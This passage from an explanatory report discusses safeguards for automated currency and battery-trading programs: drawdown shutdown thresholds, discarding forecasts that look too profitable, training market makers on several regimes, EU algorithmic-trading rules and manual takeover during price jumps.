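Dempster and Leemans also limit the size of the network's weights, because a large jump, for instance after a central bank intervention, can make them unstable. When any weight reaches a set size, the program shrinks all of them by the same factor.

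In a test on one-minute prices from January 2000 to January 2002, the system earned 5,104 pips in 3,337 trades, or about 26% a year. The test included a fixed spread of 2 pips but assumed no slippage. The profit averaged 1.53 pips per trade, so that much slippage on each trade would have erased it. Early results on data up to January 2004 suggested that profits were shrinking.

The researchers switched only the top layer on and off. At a medium level of risk aversion, turning it on raised the score for profit and risk from 0.69 to 0.86, even though they had tuned the fixed settings used for comparison on the test data too. They did not test the system without the risk layer, so the results don't show how much the stop or the shutdown contributed.

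Trading only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. London time may be the most useful protection in the design. The pound's crash of 2016 and the yen's jump of 2019 both came outside those hours, so a system that also closed its positions at 5 p.m. would have avoided them. It would still have been exposed to the franc's jump at 9:30 a.m.

The shutdown rule acts after the loss, so it suits slow decay better than a jump. Choosing its threshold involves a trade-off. The table assumes a program with 10% annual volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 1 that later loses its edge completely. The waiting times are averages for a random walk with drift, starting from a profit peak.

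| Shutdown after a drawdown of | Time to a false alarm while the program works | Time to shutdown once it has stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 15% | 8 years | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 25 years | 4 years |

A 10% threshold reacts fairly quickly but regularly shuts down a program that works. At 20%, false alarms are rare, but a useless program trades for four years on average before it stops.

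### Discarding a forecast that looks too profitable

*Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026) presents a design that treats very attractive forecasts as a warning. The paper simulates a program that buys power for a large battery when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, using forecasts to help decide whether to trade now or wait for a better price.

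After each decision, the program calculates its planned profit twice, once with the forecasts and once using only the orders already in the market. If the forecasts raise the planned profit by more than a threshold, the program treats them as wrong. It then follows the plan based on existing orders and, for every contract open at that point, ignores forecasts until trading in that contract ends. Each day it resets the threshold to the value that would have earned the most over a recent 30-day period.

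On German data from February 2023 to December 2024, the system earned 1% to 27% more than one without forecasts for batteries that take two hours to empty, and 13% to 42% more for four-hour batteries. For one-hour batteries, it earned less than the one without forecasts. The safeguard eliminated the severe drawdowns, but its false alarms were the main reason that profits ended slightly below those of the best fixed settings, which an owner could only have known afterwards.

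In currencies, such a rule would catch the model that became almost certain of a rise after the euro fell 29% against the franc, but it would miss a carry model that forecast its usual 2% in August 2024. The fallback is also weaker in currencies. The battery's plan without forecasts never loses money, because it only matches buy and sell orders that already exist. The equivalent for a currency program is to hold no position, but a program that already has one must first find somebody to trade with.

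### Training on many regimes

Developers can also train a program on difficult markets instead of limiting it from outside. Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, did this with a market maker, a program that constantly offers to buy and sell and earns the spread. A market maker loses money when most orders come from one side. If traders mostly sell to it while the price falls, it accumulates a position that keeps losing value.

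They used reinforcement learning in a simulated order book. The first version trained on balanced orders. The robust version trained on one-sided periods averaging about 60 market orders, in which the chance that the next order was a purchase ranged from 20% to 80%. It also received an estimate of the current imbalance from a change-point detector of the kind Adams and MacKay proposed. The table shows results for periods of this typical length, with the first version's average profit in a balanced market set to 100.

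| Program | Market | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on balanced orders | Balanced | 100 | 10 |
| Trained on balanced orders | One-sided periods | −39 | 34 |
| Trained on one-sided periods | One-sided periods | 37 | 11 |

When the one-sided periods became longer, up to an average of 240 orders, the first version's results got steadily worse. The robust version stayed profitable on average at every length, though it earned less in the longer periods.

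Moret and Lillo then mixed short and long periods at random. The robust version's average profit fell by 6.1%, and its worst results became worse. When each period also had an 85% chance of continuing in the same direction as the last, the average fell by 15.8% and the results spread further on the losing side. A leveraged account that suffers one of the worst outcomes may not last long enough to earn the average profit.

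Further training, weighted towards the scenarios where the program did badly, raised the average by about 14% and 17% in the two tests and cut the standard deviation by a quarter. Part of this gain came from the extra training alone. The paper reports that the same amount of training on randomly chosen scenarios gave averages 9.4% and 7.0% lower, based on a single training run for each method.

All these scenarios have the same range of imbalance as the training data, and none includes a sudden disappearance of bids. The profits exclude fees and the cost of closing the final position, and the study doesn't use currency data. The study is good evidence that training on several regimes helps with longer or more persistent versions of those regimes, but it provides little evidence about a jump.

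### What the EU rules cover

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in financial instruments where a computer algorithm automatically sets individual order parameters, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) explains. A private trader's expert advisor fits this definition if it trades contracts for differences, but the detailed duties in the technical standard RTS 6 fall on investment firms.

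These firms must have a kill function that cancels all their unexecuted orders immediately. It doesn't close positions, so it shares the main weakness of FXCM's breakers. Firms must also assess and validate their systems every year and run stress tests, including tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A firm can pass those volume tests without knowing how much it would lose in a 9% price jump.

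ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to help national regulators supervise these firms more consistently. It covers governance, testing, bought-in systems and pre-trade controls, which block faulty orders before they reach the market. The law firm Linklaters notes that the guidance on pre-trade controls draws on a review after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets. Under the briefing, regulators should check how firms consider the use of artificial intelligence in their yearly assessment, and firms should be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions.

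Linklaters also warns that many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. This matters for programs that keep learning while they trade, such as Dempster and Leemans's, because the program a firm validates in January may behave differently by June. The briefing is not binding, and firms don't have to explain departures from it (CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*).

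These standards do not require testing of a program that a private trader runs at home. Private traders rely instead on rules that apply to their brokers, mainly the leverage caps and negative balance protection.

### When a person takes over

Switching the program off and making trading decisions manually is the oldest safeguard, but it is too slow for the fastest jumps. In October 2016, the pound fell from $1.26 to its low in 38 seconds. The dollar's fall against the yen on 30 July 2026 took about 50 minutes, and if the pace was steady, a person who needed ten minutes to notice and act would have avoided four fifths of it.

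Human traders may be more useful after the first minutes, as they were on EBS the day the franc jumped. But IG's staff handled orders manually that day, and its clients got worse fills than those of FXCM and FxPro. Dempster and Leemans also cite people's tendency to hold on to losing positions as a reason to automate the stop.

A person can contribute most before the jump, by judging whether a central bank might give up a peg and choosing J accordingly. A person can also help after a shutdown, when somebody has to decide whether the program is broken or its losses were just bad luck. That decision is hard too, as the trend followers' recovery after May 2025 showed.

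Private owners also have to be awake and at the screen to take over from the system, and many Europeans are not in the late hours when the pound crashed and the yen made several of its jumps. The loss from a jump in those hours depends largely on the size of the position.
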